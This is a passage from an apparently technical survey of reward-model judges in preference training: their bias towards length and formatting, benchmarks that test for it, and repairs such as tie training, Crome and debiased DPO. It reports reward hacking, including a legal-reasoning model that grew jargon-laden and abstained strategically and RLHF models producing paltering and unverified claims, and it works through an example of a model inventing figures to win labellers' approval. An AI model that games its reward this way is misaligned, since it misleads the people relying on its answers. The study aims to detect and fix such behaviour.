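Training on a fifth of the contrast set raised accuracy on the rest to 90.7 per cent, while accuracy on the ordinary examples fell to 89.3 per cent. The same program generated the training and test edits, so the model may have learned patterns specific to that program instead of the intended distinction. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one published example, the people are on "a rocky mountain trail", and the contrast set labels "a forest trail" a contradiction, although a mountain trail can run through a forest.

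The two shop paragraphs that differ only in saying 9 or 15 per cent would make a good contrast pair. A judge that gives them the same score isn't checking the arithmetic, even if headings and jargon don't raise its scores.

### Benchmarks that set substance against style

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of change. It has about 1,300 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. Outside the safety section, GPT-4o wrote both answers, so authorship doesn't indicate which one is right. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. In the chat section, concise right answers average 40 tokens and formatted wrong answers average 489.

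Pairing each of the three styles of right answer with each of the three styles of wrong answer gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three hard ones. One judge gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

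| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary judge that sees only style | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on Skywork data (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same with extra relabelled data (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

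The Skywork judge in the second row had the best average in the original study, yet scored below chance on the hard comparisons. The hard score alone isn't enough to test a judge, however. SOLAR did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, which suggests it favors plain text. A judge that responds to substance should have three high scores with little difference between them.

The last two rows come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which has the highest RM-Bench scores here. Its judges have no more than 8 billion parameters, so the improvement isn't due to size. They trained on 26 million pairs screened by people and models, with annotators using search engines and running code to check answers. Adding 12 million unscreened pairs to an earlier version didn't produce a similar improvement. The row for Gemma, from *Patterning in Practice* (2026), also suggests that the training data matters,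 since a judge trained recently on the older Skywork collection has the old weakness. But RM-Bench takes many of its prompts from well-known public test sets, and it is hard to rule out that the 26 million public pairs include some of them.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid that problem in *RewardBench 2* by using mostly unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six sections, the judge must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Those five sections cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety and staying on topic. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The judge should score "red" and "green" similarly, and both well above any wrong answer.

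The best Skywork-Reward-V2 judge scores 86.5 on RewardBench 2 but only 67.8 on precise instructions. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-27B a library of rubrics, checklists and checking tools to consult as needed. This raised its RewardBench 2 score from 81.1 to 85.0, close to the Skywork judge's, and its RM-Bench average from 89.8 to 91.5. Pasting the same sort of material into the prompt made the model worse. These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

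A judge can score high on one benchmark and do badly on another. Chen, Jiang and colleagues also report results from IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a judge ranks answers by how closely they follow instructions. The 8B Skywork judge averaged 92.8 on RM-Bench, but its rank correlation on IF-RewardBench was 0.133, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect ranking. Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.513.

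The benchmarks also contain shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches a dataset for features that predict its labels. In RewardBench 2, it found that length and formatting helped to identify rejected answers in the section on staying on topic, and that headings did so in the section on factual accuracy. Length helped to predict the labels even in the section where questions have several right answers. Like the style-only classifier of Curci and colleagues, this shows only that a judge could use such cues.

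### From test scores to training

A reward model's benchmark score can predict its performance in one use better than in another. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to a range of tasks, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The benchmark was much less useful as a guide to reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and some top-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different family than the model being trained.

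Training can also expose a fault gradually, so a test at the peak of performance can miss it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports on 4-billion-parameter models trained with judges that reason before giving a verdict. With a specially trained judge, the model's quality rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. With an off-the-shelf judge of the same size, the rating at that point was 542.

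The same tests work on the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO if the developer keeps the reference model. On RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that one DPO model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 47.8 per cent when they left the reference model out of the calculation.

### Looking for unknown shortcuts

Every test so far starts with a feature that somebody suspected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found the familiar biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence. It also found that scores depended on answer order and were higher for the styles of particular models, a bias that training on pairs labelled by source would be expected to produce. There may be other such biases that nobody has thought to test for.

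Several recent methods use a model to suggest which biases to test for. *BiasScope* (2026) alters test answers to trigger known biases and asks the judge to explain its mistakes. A second model uses the explanations to propose new biases, which the method tests before adding them to its list and repeating the process. *RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes reasons why a reward model scored one text higher than another, then changes the texts to test those reasons. From 50 pairs, it derived six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers.

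That last one would be hard to guess in advance. It is directly relevant to hollow output because "about 70 per cent likely" looks like careful analysis even when nothing supports the figure.

*BiasReducer* (2026) searches for biases inside the reward model instead of asking another model to suggest them. It breaks the internal representation of a text into many components and ranks them by their influence on the score. This may catch a bias that no model would describe, but someone still has to decide whether an influential component represents a shortcut or real quality.

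A wide search also produces false alarms. If a program tests 200 harmless features at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 10 will look like biases by chance. Any bias it finds therefore needs to be confirmed on new pairs. If a model proposes the biases to test, it may also miss those it shares with the judge.

### A test procedure

For a judge meant to recognise substance in business answers, a developer could combine these methods in the following order:

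1. List the suspected shortcuts before looking at any results. For each one, take the training pairs in which only one text has the feature and count how often that text is the chosen one.
2. Split held-out accuracy according to whether each feature favours the right or the wrong text. A large gap is an early warning.
3. Build counterfactual pairs by double rewriting, with at least two rewriting models, and discard pairs that also differ in other measurable ways. With 100 pairs, a skew near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and halving that takes 400.
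4. Have people with the relevant expertise judge the pairs, allow them to record ties, and report how often they were unanimous as well as what the majority chose.
5. Build contrast pairs that change a fact and leave the style alone, such as 15 per cent against 9 per cent in the shop answer.
6. Put the two together as RM-Bench does, in the judge's own field. The plain answer with the right figure should beat the wrong one with four bold headings about as often as it does when the styles match.
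7. Run an automatic search for further biases, and confirm whatever it finds on pairs that the search did not use.
8. If the judge will supply a reward, repeat steps 3 to 6 during training on what the trained model currently writes. Have experts read some of its highest-scoring answers too, since those are where a new shortcut is likely to appear first.

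## Repairs: ties, counterfactual pairs and corrected objectives

Repairing a judge that fails these tests means changing the texts, the labels or the training objective, because more pairs from the same source won't help. Each repair requires knowing something in advance, such as which texts are equally good, what makes an answer better, or which spurious feature to correct.

### Tie training

Moya and colleagues recommend adding ties to the training data. For the shop owner's question, one tie could pair the calculating answer in plain prose with the same answer under four bold headings. Another could pair two padded answers of different lengths, since neither helps the owner. The developer tosses a coin to decide which text in each tie counts as chosen, then mixes the ties with the ordinary pairs without changing the loss.

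Labelling ties by coin flip penalises any judge that prefers one of the two texts. If a judge favours the longer text by a margin of 1.39, it gives that text a probability of 0.80 of being labelled the better one. When the coin picks the longer text, training widens the margin with a force of 0.20. When it picks the shorter text, training narrows the margin with a force of 0.80. The average force is therefore 0.30 towards zero, and the two forces balance only when the margin is zero. Both texts have the same substance, so the tie puts no direct pressure on the weight for substance.

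In the earlier example with two features, substance and length, we can add one tie for each pair, between two texts that differ only in length. This lowers the best weight on length from 1.39 to about 0.57 and the weight on substance from 0.85 to about 0.77.

| What the better text has | Share of pairs | Margin without ties | Margin with ties | Choice with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sign of substance and the greater length | 56% | 2.23 | 1.34 | Right |
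| Only the greater length | 24% | 0.54 | −0.20 | Wrong |
| Only the sign of substance | 14% | −0.54 | 0.20 | Right |
| Neither | 6% | −2.23 | −1.34 | Wrong |

The judge now decides every pair on substance. Its accuracy on data similar to its training data falls from 80 to 70 per cent, but it stays at 70 when length is unrelated to quality, while the accuracy of the judge trained without ties drops to 50. Choosing between them by held-out accuracy would therefore again favour the worse judge.

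The number of ties also matters. In this example, length has the larger weight, and therefore decides every pair, until there are about 55 ties for every 100 ordinary pairs. Real texts differ by degrees, so the change would be more gradual with them.

### What the guarantee covers

The earlier formula for the weight on length shows why ties work. With t ties per ordinary pair, and D as the mean squared difference in length within a tie, it becomes:

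weight on length = (2/β) · (C·m_s − K·m_c) / (C·(S + t·D) − K²)

Ties don't change the numerator, because random labels make the average difference in length zero and the tied texts don't differ in substance. They only increase the denominator, so the weight on length shrinks whether mean bias or correlation leakage produced it. In the earlier case with both mechanisms, adding one tie per pair with D = 1 reduces the weight on length from 0.13 to 0.06 and raises the weight on substance from 0.33 to 0.37 (in multiples of 2/β).

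Moya and colleagues prove a version for any number of features. The proof assumes fixed features and small margins, as before, along with exact ties and a further regularity condition. With a single spurious feature, ties never increase the approximate harm from a change in how that feature relates to quality. With several, the proof shows only that ties reduce a combined measure of the spurious weights, and it doesn't rule out that one of those weights grows.

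Ties can reduce a judge's reliance on spurious features that the developer hasn't identified. If tied texts differ in jargon and sentence length, training tends to reduce the weight on both. Ties don't correct for a feature that never varies between the tied texts. Random labels push the judge only towards indifference to a feature, so they also avoid the overcorrection in the *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* repair, which always put the unwanted feature in the rejected text.

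### What happened in the experiments

In the experiment with scrambled features, making ties a quarter of the training data raised the neural network's accuracy on reversed correlations from about 25 to about 70 per cent. The gain appeared only with larger training sets, because with few pairs most of the error came from having too little data.

In the hotel test, Moya and colleagues added ties between hotels that were nearly equal in quality but differed greatly in irrelevant details such as lobby size.

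| Irrelevant details in the test pairs | Ordinary pairs only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Follow quality, as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Unrelated to quality | 74% | 83% |
| Follow quality in reverse | 64% | 87% |

Ties that differed little in the irrelevant details raised the last figure only to 77 per cent, so the contrast within a tie matters. The ties were added to the full set of ordinary pairs, so the repaired model also trained on more data. That probably doesn't explain the gain, since 64 times as many ordinary pairs had not helped the neural network.

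Ties did not reduce the hotel model's accuracy on data like its training data, but they lowered accuracy by ten points in the two-feature example. The hotel descriptions state the price, distance and star rating, so the model has other reliable evidence to use when it stops using lobby size. A model that can't distinguish sound analysis from plausible analysis has no such evidence. The hotel result is therefore probably too optimistic about how ties would affect accuracy in detecting hollow output.

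### Who decides that two texts tie?

In tie training, the difficulty is finding texts that are equally good rather than choosing the better one. Moya and colleagues suggest three ways to find them. A developer who knows the spurious feature can edit it directly. If the developer only suspects certain features, such as verbosity and formatting, they can rewrite texts to vary those features without changing the content. A developer whoَ doesn't suspect any particular feature can pair answers taken from other prompts. Moya and colleagues describe constructing ties automatically as an open problem.

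If annotators can't see that one of two calculations is wrong, they will mistakenly call the answers a tie, and the judge will learn from the random labels to ignore correctness. In the two-feature example, one false tie for every pair that differs only in substance would cut the weight on substance from 0.85 to about 0.32 and leave the weight on length almost unchanged.

An objection in a forum discussion of the method concerns this limit. Suppose annotators label the ordinary pairs by how good each output looks at a glance, which correlates at 0.8 with its real quality. The model will then rely almost entirely on that impression, because nothing predicts the labels better. The developer wants ties between equally good outputs but can't observe quality directly, so the best substitute is how good an output looks after careful checking. That correlates at 0.95 with real quality and shares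 many of the quick impression's errors. Ties based on careful checking can't teach the model to recognize differences in quality that careful checking misses.

The method's defenders accepted this, but argued that such ties still reduce the weight on the quick impression and on any other spurious features that differ within a tie. They added that tie training is designed to keep a model from learning the wrong rule from good labels, not to correct bad labels.

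The formula supports the reply. Suppose that quick and careful impressions correlate at 0.85, that both are normally distributed with variance 1, and that annotators usually choose the text that looks better at a glance. If the chosen text scores 0.4 higher on average on the quick impression, ordinary training gives that impression a weight of 0.40 and the careful one a weight of zero. Adding one tied pair for each ordinary pair, with ties between texts that look equally good after careful checking, changes the weights to 0.20 and 0.17. The model now uses the careful impression, although no ordinary label was based on it. Ties do not correct errors that careful checking misses.

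Labelling near-ties by coin flip keeps annotators' biases out of the labels. A developer might prefer to check each near-tie more closely and label the slightly better text as chosen, but that takes more work, and spurious features sway judgements most easily when differences in quality are small. If the annotators lean even slightly towards longer texts, their labels would strengthen the bias that the exercise was supposed to remove.

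### Choosing the most useful ties

Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both texts the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure its margin on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model from the original starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

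For a log-linear model, they derive how much a tie with margin m should reduce reliance on spurious features, on average:

expected reduction ∝ m · tanh(m/2)

The tanh factor, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how hard the tie pushes. The other factor, m, appears because a large margin also suggests that the tied outputs differ in the features the model relies on. A tie with a margin of 2 should help about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5 (1.52 against 0.12). This result assumes that differences within ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as differences within ordinary pairs.

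The researchers also tested a rule that requires more computation. It estimates each tie's influence from its gradient and the curvature of the loss, and it can identify ties that would worsen the result. In the log-linear experiments, these estimates correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8 per cent of cases. But the simple margin rule performed about as well, and it needs only the scores that the model and its reference assign to each text.

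Both language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and reversed the spurious correlations at test time. One was a new version of the hotel task. In the other, the better answer was always the safe one, and the researchers inserted emojis so that safe answers usually had more of them during training and fewer at test time.

| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
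|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool, because random selection then picks nearly the same ties.

Every candidate in these tests came from an edit that the researchers controlled, such as removing the emojis from an answer. In a pool that annotators have judged, a large margin can also occur because one text really is better and the annotators missed it. The rule would tend to select these false ties. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are false ties and 25 of them are among the 100 largest margins, false ties rise from 5 per cent of the pool to 25 per cent of the selection. A developer should therefore have experts recheck the selected ties, which is practical because there are few of them.

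### Teaching sensitivity as well as indifference

Training on ties teaches a judge which differences to ignore, but it can't teach the judge to detect a wrong calculation. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines ties with counterfactual pairs in a method called Crome. Crome builds on RRM (robust reward model), a 2024 method by Tianqi Liu and colleagues that adds comparisons between answers outside their original context and treats some of these comparisons as neutral.

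Crome first prompts a strong model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to list the attributes that make an answer to a given question good. For the shop owner, these might include accuracy and relevance to the March figures. Gemini then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse on one attribute while changing as little else as possible. The better version becomes the chosen text in a causal pair, which trains the model being taught to be sensitive to that attribute.

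To make a neutral pair, Crome takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. The calculating answer and the padded one are equally useless to somebody who asks how to prune an apple tree, so the pair counts as a tie. A judge that still prefers the longer answer must be responding to something other than usefulness. With m as the margin, the loss on such a pair is:

tie loss = −½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)]

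This is the average of the losses under the two possible labels, so it has the same effect as choosing the label by coin toss many times. Crome adds it to the Bradley-Terry loss on the original and causal pairs. It keeps only the synthetic pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or uncertain.

Srivastava and colleagues trained judges on the UltraFeedback dataset and tested them on the original RewardBench. A pairwise judge compares two texts directly, while a scoring judge rates each one separately. The last column covers the benchmark's section of difficult conversational comparisons.

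| Base model and type of judge | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome | Crome minus RRM, Chat-Hard section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, pairwise | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, scoring | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pairwise | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, scoring | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, pairwise | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 | +6.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, scoring | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | +4.3 |

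Crome has the best average in every row, mostly because of its gains in safety and reasoning. On difficult conversations, it beat RRM in only three of six cases. Difficult conversations are probably more relevant to hollow answers than refusals or code are, so the averages overstate how well the method suits this purpose.

The researchers also tested the judges on reWordBench, which changes the surface of a text by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant material. The best Crome judge beat the others on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy was still about 20 per cent lower than on the unaltered benchmark, while RRM's was about 22 per cent lower. Crome's advantage therefore comes mainly from higher overall accuracy and only slightly from greater stability.

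When Crome and RRM each picked the best of 32 answers to a prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45 per cent of cases and RRM's in 22 per cent, and the rest were ties. Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the pairs, so the strength of the rewriting model seems to matter.

Judges trained with causal pairs alone did worse than those also trained with neutral pairs, however the researchers made the neutral pairs. Neutral pairs made with unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best neutral pairs came from rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. These pairs are much closer to ties in the sense of Moya and colleagues. Paraphrasing is simpler but may change the content by accident.

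Unrelated questions require little labelling work because the developer knows the label without judging either answer. However, a network can easily recognise when an answer doesn't fit the question, so it could learn to ignore length only in those cases and go on rewarding it everywhere else. The benchmark results suggest that some of the insensitivity to length carries over to other cases, but they don't establish how much.

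Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised setting, the error in the judge's weights depends mainly on the number of quality attributes and only weakly on the number of spurious ones. The proof assumes perfect counterfactuals, in which changing a quality attribute doesn't change any spurious feature. Real rewrites break this assumption, as the revised shop paragraph did, and the neutral pairs are included partly to compensate for this.

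Crome doesn't require a list of shortcuts, but it does require a model that can identify what makes an answer substantive and add or remove it on request. If that model "improves" the padded shop answer by adding a confident paragraph on seasonality, the causal pair will train the judge to reward hollow answers.

### Inverting ties to cancel a known bias

Sometimes a dataset contains many ties labeled as preferences. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found this while teaching a model facts from a set of documents. In each of their pairs, the chosen text was a reference answer and the rejected text was the model's own answer to the same question. About two-thirds of the model's answers were factually correct. Ordinary DPO lowered the probability of these answers too, although they differed from the reference only in length, format and wording.

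Their method asks a judge whether each rejected answer is factually right. If it is wrong, DPO trains on the pair as usual. If it is right, the labels swap, so the model learns to prefer its own style on that pair. With p as the share of pairs that have a real factual difference, each swapped pair gets this weight:

w = p / (1 − p)

Suppose that two of five pairs have a factual difference and three are ties. Then p is 0.4 and w is two-thirds. The two ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style with a force of 2, and the three swapped pairs push it back with a force of 3 × 2/3, which is also 2. The pushes on style cancel, leaving only the push towards the right facts from the two ordinary pairs.

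Inverted labels can cancel the bias, whereas random labels would only reduce it. However, the method relies on the strong assumption that the difference in style is the same in every pair. This is plausible when one template produced all the chosen texts and one model produced all the rejected ones, as in many datasets labelled by source. The assumption fails in the two-feature example, where the chosen text is longer in only 80 per cent of ordinary pairs. With one inverted tie per pair, the formula gives a weight of 1, but a weight of 0.6 (0.8 minus 0.2) would be enough to cancel the bias, so the judge would learn to prefer short texts.

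Even with the right weight, the cancellation is exact only at the start of training. As the judge learns to use substance, the ordinary pairs where length and substance agree push its weight on length up less, while the inverted ties keep pushing it down. In the same example, with a weight of 0.6, the judge's weight on length ends at about −0.14. Yamamoto and Kawahara acknowledge that their method doesn't remove leakage between correlated features, and they limit the amount of training to stay near the starting point.

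On multiple-choice questions about long stories, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 56.2 per cent after reading synthetic texts about those stories. The best score was 56.5 with ordinary DPO and 59.2 with the new method. This gain is probably real but small. Three runs of the new method with different random seeds averaged 58.6, with a standard deviation of 1.75, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test itself.

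The evidence is stronger on a test about facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. The model answered 88.5 per cent correctly before preference training, 73.8 per cent after ordinary DPO, and 98.2 per cent after the new method. Ordinary DPO did more damage where more of the rejected answers were right. Qwen3-8B, with 87 per cent of its rejected answers right, lost 35.9 points, while Gemma4-E2B, with 27 per cent right, lost 1.1. This pattern supports the explanation that the ties caused the harm. However, these are single runs, and the researchers did not compare inverted labels with random ones.

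Inversion also taught the model not to stop, because every reference answer ended in the same way and training lowered the probability of these answers on most pairs. Early versions repeated the same sentence until they reached the length limit. Yamamoto and Kawahara excluded the marker that ends an answer from the calculation, but 2.8 per cent of outputs still ran to the limit even at the best checkpoint on the story questions.

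The number of ties the judge finds depends on how thorough its check is. When it compared only the two answers, it found about 11 per cent of the rejected multiple-choice answers factually wrong. When it also had the source article and discounted generic answers that drew little on the article's wording, the figure rose to about 33 per cent. The quicker check would have swapped the labels on many pairs where the reference answer was better. A developer working with business reports has only the quicker check, because no article contains the right answer.

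### Changing the objective

When a developer knows that length is the problem, there is a simpler repair. In 2024, Ryan Park and colleagues added a length term to DPO:

loss = −ln σ( DPO margin + a · (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

The added term accounts for part of each label during training, so the model learns only the rest. The term is removed after training. In the two-feature example, where the longer text counts as one step longer, the learned weight on length is 1.39 minus the size of the term. A term of 1.39 therefore removes the length bias and leaves the weight on substance at 0.85. A term of 2 would make the weight on length −0.61, and the judge would score shorter texts higher.

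This needs no new pairs, but the developer has to know the feature, measure it and choose the right strength. It also does nothing about headings or jargon unless each gets its own term. A related method, SamPO, compares an equal number of tokens from each text. In Yamamoto and Kawahara's tests, it scored 57.3 per cent on the story questions, better than ordinary DPO but below their own method. The trained model's answers shrank to the letter of the chosen option, with no reasoning, which suggests that removing a preference for length does not by itself create a preference for substance.

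Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming the spurious feature by changing the inside of the reward model. A reward model normally turns a text into a long list of numbers and computes its score from all of them. Their version, CausalRM, splits this information into a causal part and a non-causal part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. Four pressures shape the split during training:

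- The causal part must predict which text the labeller chose.
- A penalty limits how much information either part can hold.
- A second predictor tries to guess the label from the non-causal part, and training changes that part to make the guess fail.
- The two parts together must contain enough to reconstruct the original numbers, so the model can't simply discard what it doesn't use.

Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematics and open-ended dialogue, using 7-billion-parameter reward models. They report more accurate reward models, better results from language models trained on the scores, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

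The objective doesn't fully explain the lower sensitivity, though. It separates information that predicts the labels from information that doesn't, and a shortcut predicts the labels. If the shortcut were in the non-causal part, the second predictor would use it, and training would move it into the part that determines the score. The limit on information may remove weak or redundant cues, but there is no reason for it to remove a strong one. CausalRM may work well against irrelevant detail, but it is less likely to work when the hollow outputs in a dataset share an obvious style.

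### Comparing the repairs

No experiment here compares all of these repairs on the same data, and none measures whether a model's reports become less hollow.

| Repair | Knowledge needed in advance | Data cost | Evidence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Which outputs are equally good | Extra pairs, with no winner to choose | Proof for simple models; large gains in controlled tests | False ties teach indifference to substance |
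| Selective Tie Learning | The same, for a whole pool of ties | Fewer ties in training, plus one earlier training run | Clear gains over random selection in controlled tests | May select false ties |
| RRM | None about individual features | Existing answers in new combinations | Better than ordinary training on average in all six comparisons | Doesn't teach what substance is |
| Crome | What makes an answer good | A strong model rewrites answers | Best average in all six comparisons; mixed on difficult conversations | Inherits the rewriting model's idea of quality |
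| Style-Debiased DPO | Which rejected outputs are as good as the chosen ones | One judgement per existing pair | Small gain on story questions; large gain on changing facts | Assumes a shared difference in style |
| Length-regularised DPO | The feature and the strength of its bias | None | A related length correction gave a small gain | Leaves other shortcuts in place |
| Factored representations | None beyond the labels | None, but more complex training | Reported gains in mathematics and dialogue | A strong shortcut can count as causal |

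A developer can combine several of these repairs. For the shop owner's question, an analyst could write one sound answer and have two models restyle it as a plain paragraph, a formatted memo and a chatty email. After checking that the figures were unchanged, the developer would have three ties from one piece of expert work. Changing 15 per cent to 9 in each version would add three counterfactual pairs that differ only in correctness. Training on the ties would discourage the judge from rewarding the memo's headings, and training on the counterfactual pairs would make it more likely to check the arithmetic.

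## When hollow outputs are good enough to fool the labeller

The analyst who makes a counterfactual pair by changing 15 per cent to 9 knows which figure is right. When nobody involved in the labelling knows this, they can favour outputs that look substantive whether or not they are, and a fix that relies on the same people's judgement will repeat the mistake.

Suppose a model gives the shop owner a third answer, attributing 70 per cent of the fall in revenue to a discount code and 30 per cent to cheaper products, "based on comparable retailers". The model made up both the percentages and the comparison. A labeller who has two minutes prefers this answer to the one with the calculation because it seems to take the analysis further, and most other labellers would too. A judge trained on many such labels will reward made-up figures.

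In the earlier two-feature example, the judge that followed length got a fifth of the correctly labelled pairs wrong, so a developer could find its errors. A judge that rewards invented precision has not learned a shortcut, and it may agree with every label. It will do well on held-out pairs, and also on counterfactual pairs if the people who vote on them are as easily impressed as the labellers. Only evidence from outside the labelling process, such as the shop's sales export, can show that it is wrong.

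In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) distinguish between a judge that misrepresents the labels and labels that misrepresent what people want. Their example of misleading labels is a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### How the score comes apart from quality

Suppose a flawed judge's scores are used as the reward. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Early on this usually improves the answers, because higher-scoring answers tend to be better when they resemble the judge's training pairs. Once ordinary good answers are common, the score can rise further mainly through features the judge overrates. Answers that exploit these features were rare at first, so the training pairs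 included few of them and did little to correct their scores.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model that, before training, gives answers A and B 49 per cent of the time each and answer C 2 per cent of the time. A, B and C have a true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 for appearance. The judge's score is 60 per cent quality and 40 per cent appearance, which gives 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so C gets the highest score despite having the lowest quality.

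The formula from the derivation of DPO, in which β is the price of drifting from the original model, shows what happens to this model as the price falls:

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
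| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Quality rises while training replaces B with A, then falls sharply as C takes over. The score rises in every row, so a developer who looked only at the score would choose the last model. If the labellers give appearance a weight of 40 per cent, the score accurately measures their approval, and they would choose the last model too.

Optimising against an imperfect judge lowers quality only if the judge's errors are concentrated in the kind of text that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the ranking stays the same. Gao and colleagues work out a case in which the score is true quality plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises by half as much as the score and never falls.

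### Measurements of over-optimisation

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall without human labellers, who would have cost too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" judge and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller judges on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller judge, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of n drafts, and checked the results with the gold judge.

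The gold score rose at first and later declined. For best-of-n, the researchers fitted this curve:

gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected outputs have moved from what the original model would write. The constants α and β describe the judge, and this β is unrelated to the β in DPO. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 drafts. The researchers fitted the curve on up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

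Larger judges withstood more optimisation. Adding training pairs also helped, but only once there were more than about 2,000. Penalising drift in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, so it didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the original model.

A newer experiment measures how much extra preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the true gain in an idealised model:

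gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01, a hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 10,000 to a million, raises the limit set by the data by only 37 per cent, from 3.26σ to 4.45σ.

Experiments tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and small judges trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain followed the predicted curve closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, but growth proportional to the amount of data, or to its square root, fitted much worse. The overall trend remained when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

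That result is less reassuring for hollow outputs, because errors that most labellers share don't average out as random ones do. Both experiments also treated the gold judge's labels as correct by definition, so they measured only how far a judge departs from those labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model on the scores.

Training without a separate judge does not avoid the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and related methods deteriorate in a similar way when training moves a model far from its starting point.

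Two studies measured what the outputs looked like after training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. On 320 held-out examples, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers grew by an average of 86 words and had more citations and legal jargon, and a score for how confident and lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from answers that avoid committing to a conclusion.

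*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. More than 80 per cent of their answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48 per cent increase. On a benchmark of shopping advice, the answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. The padded answer to the shop owner contains at least empty rhetoric.

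### Did training teach models to mislead people?

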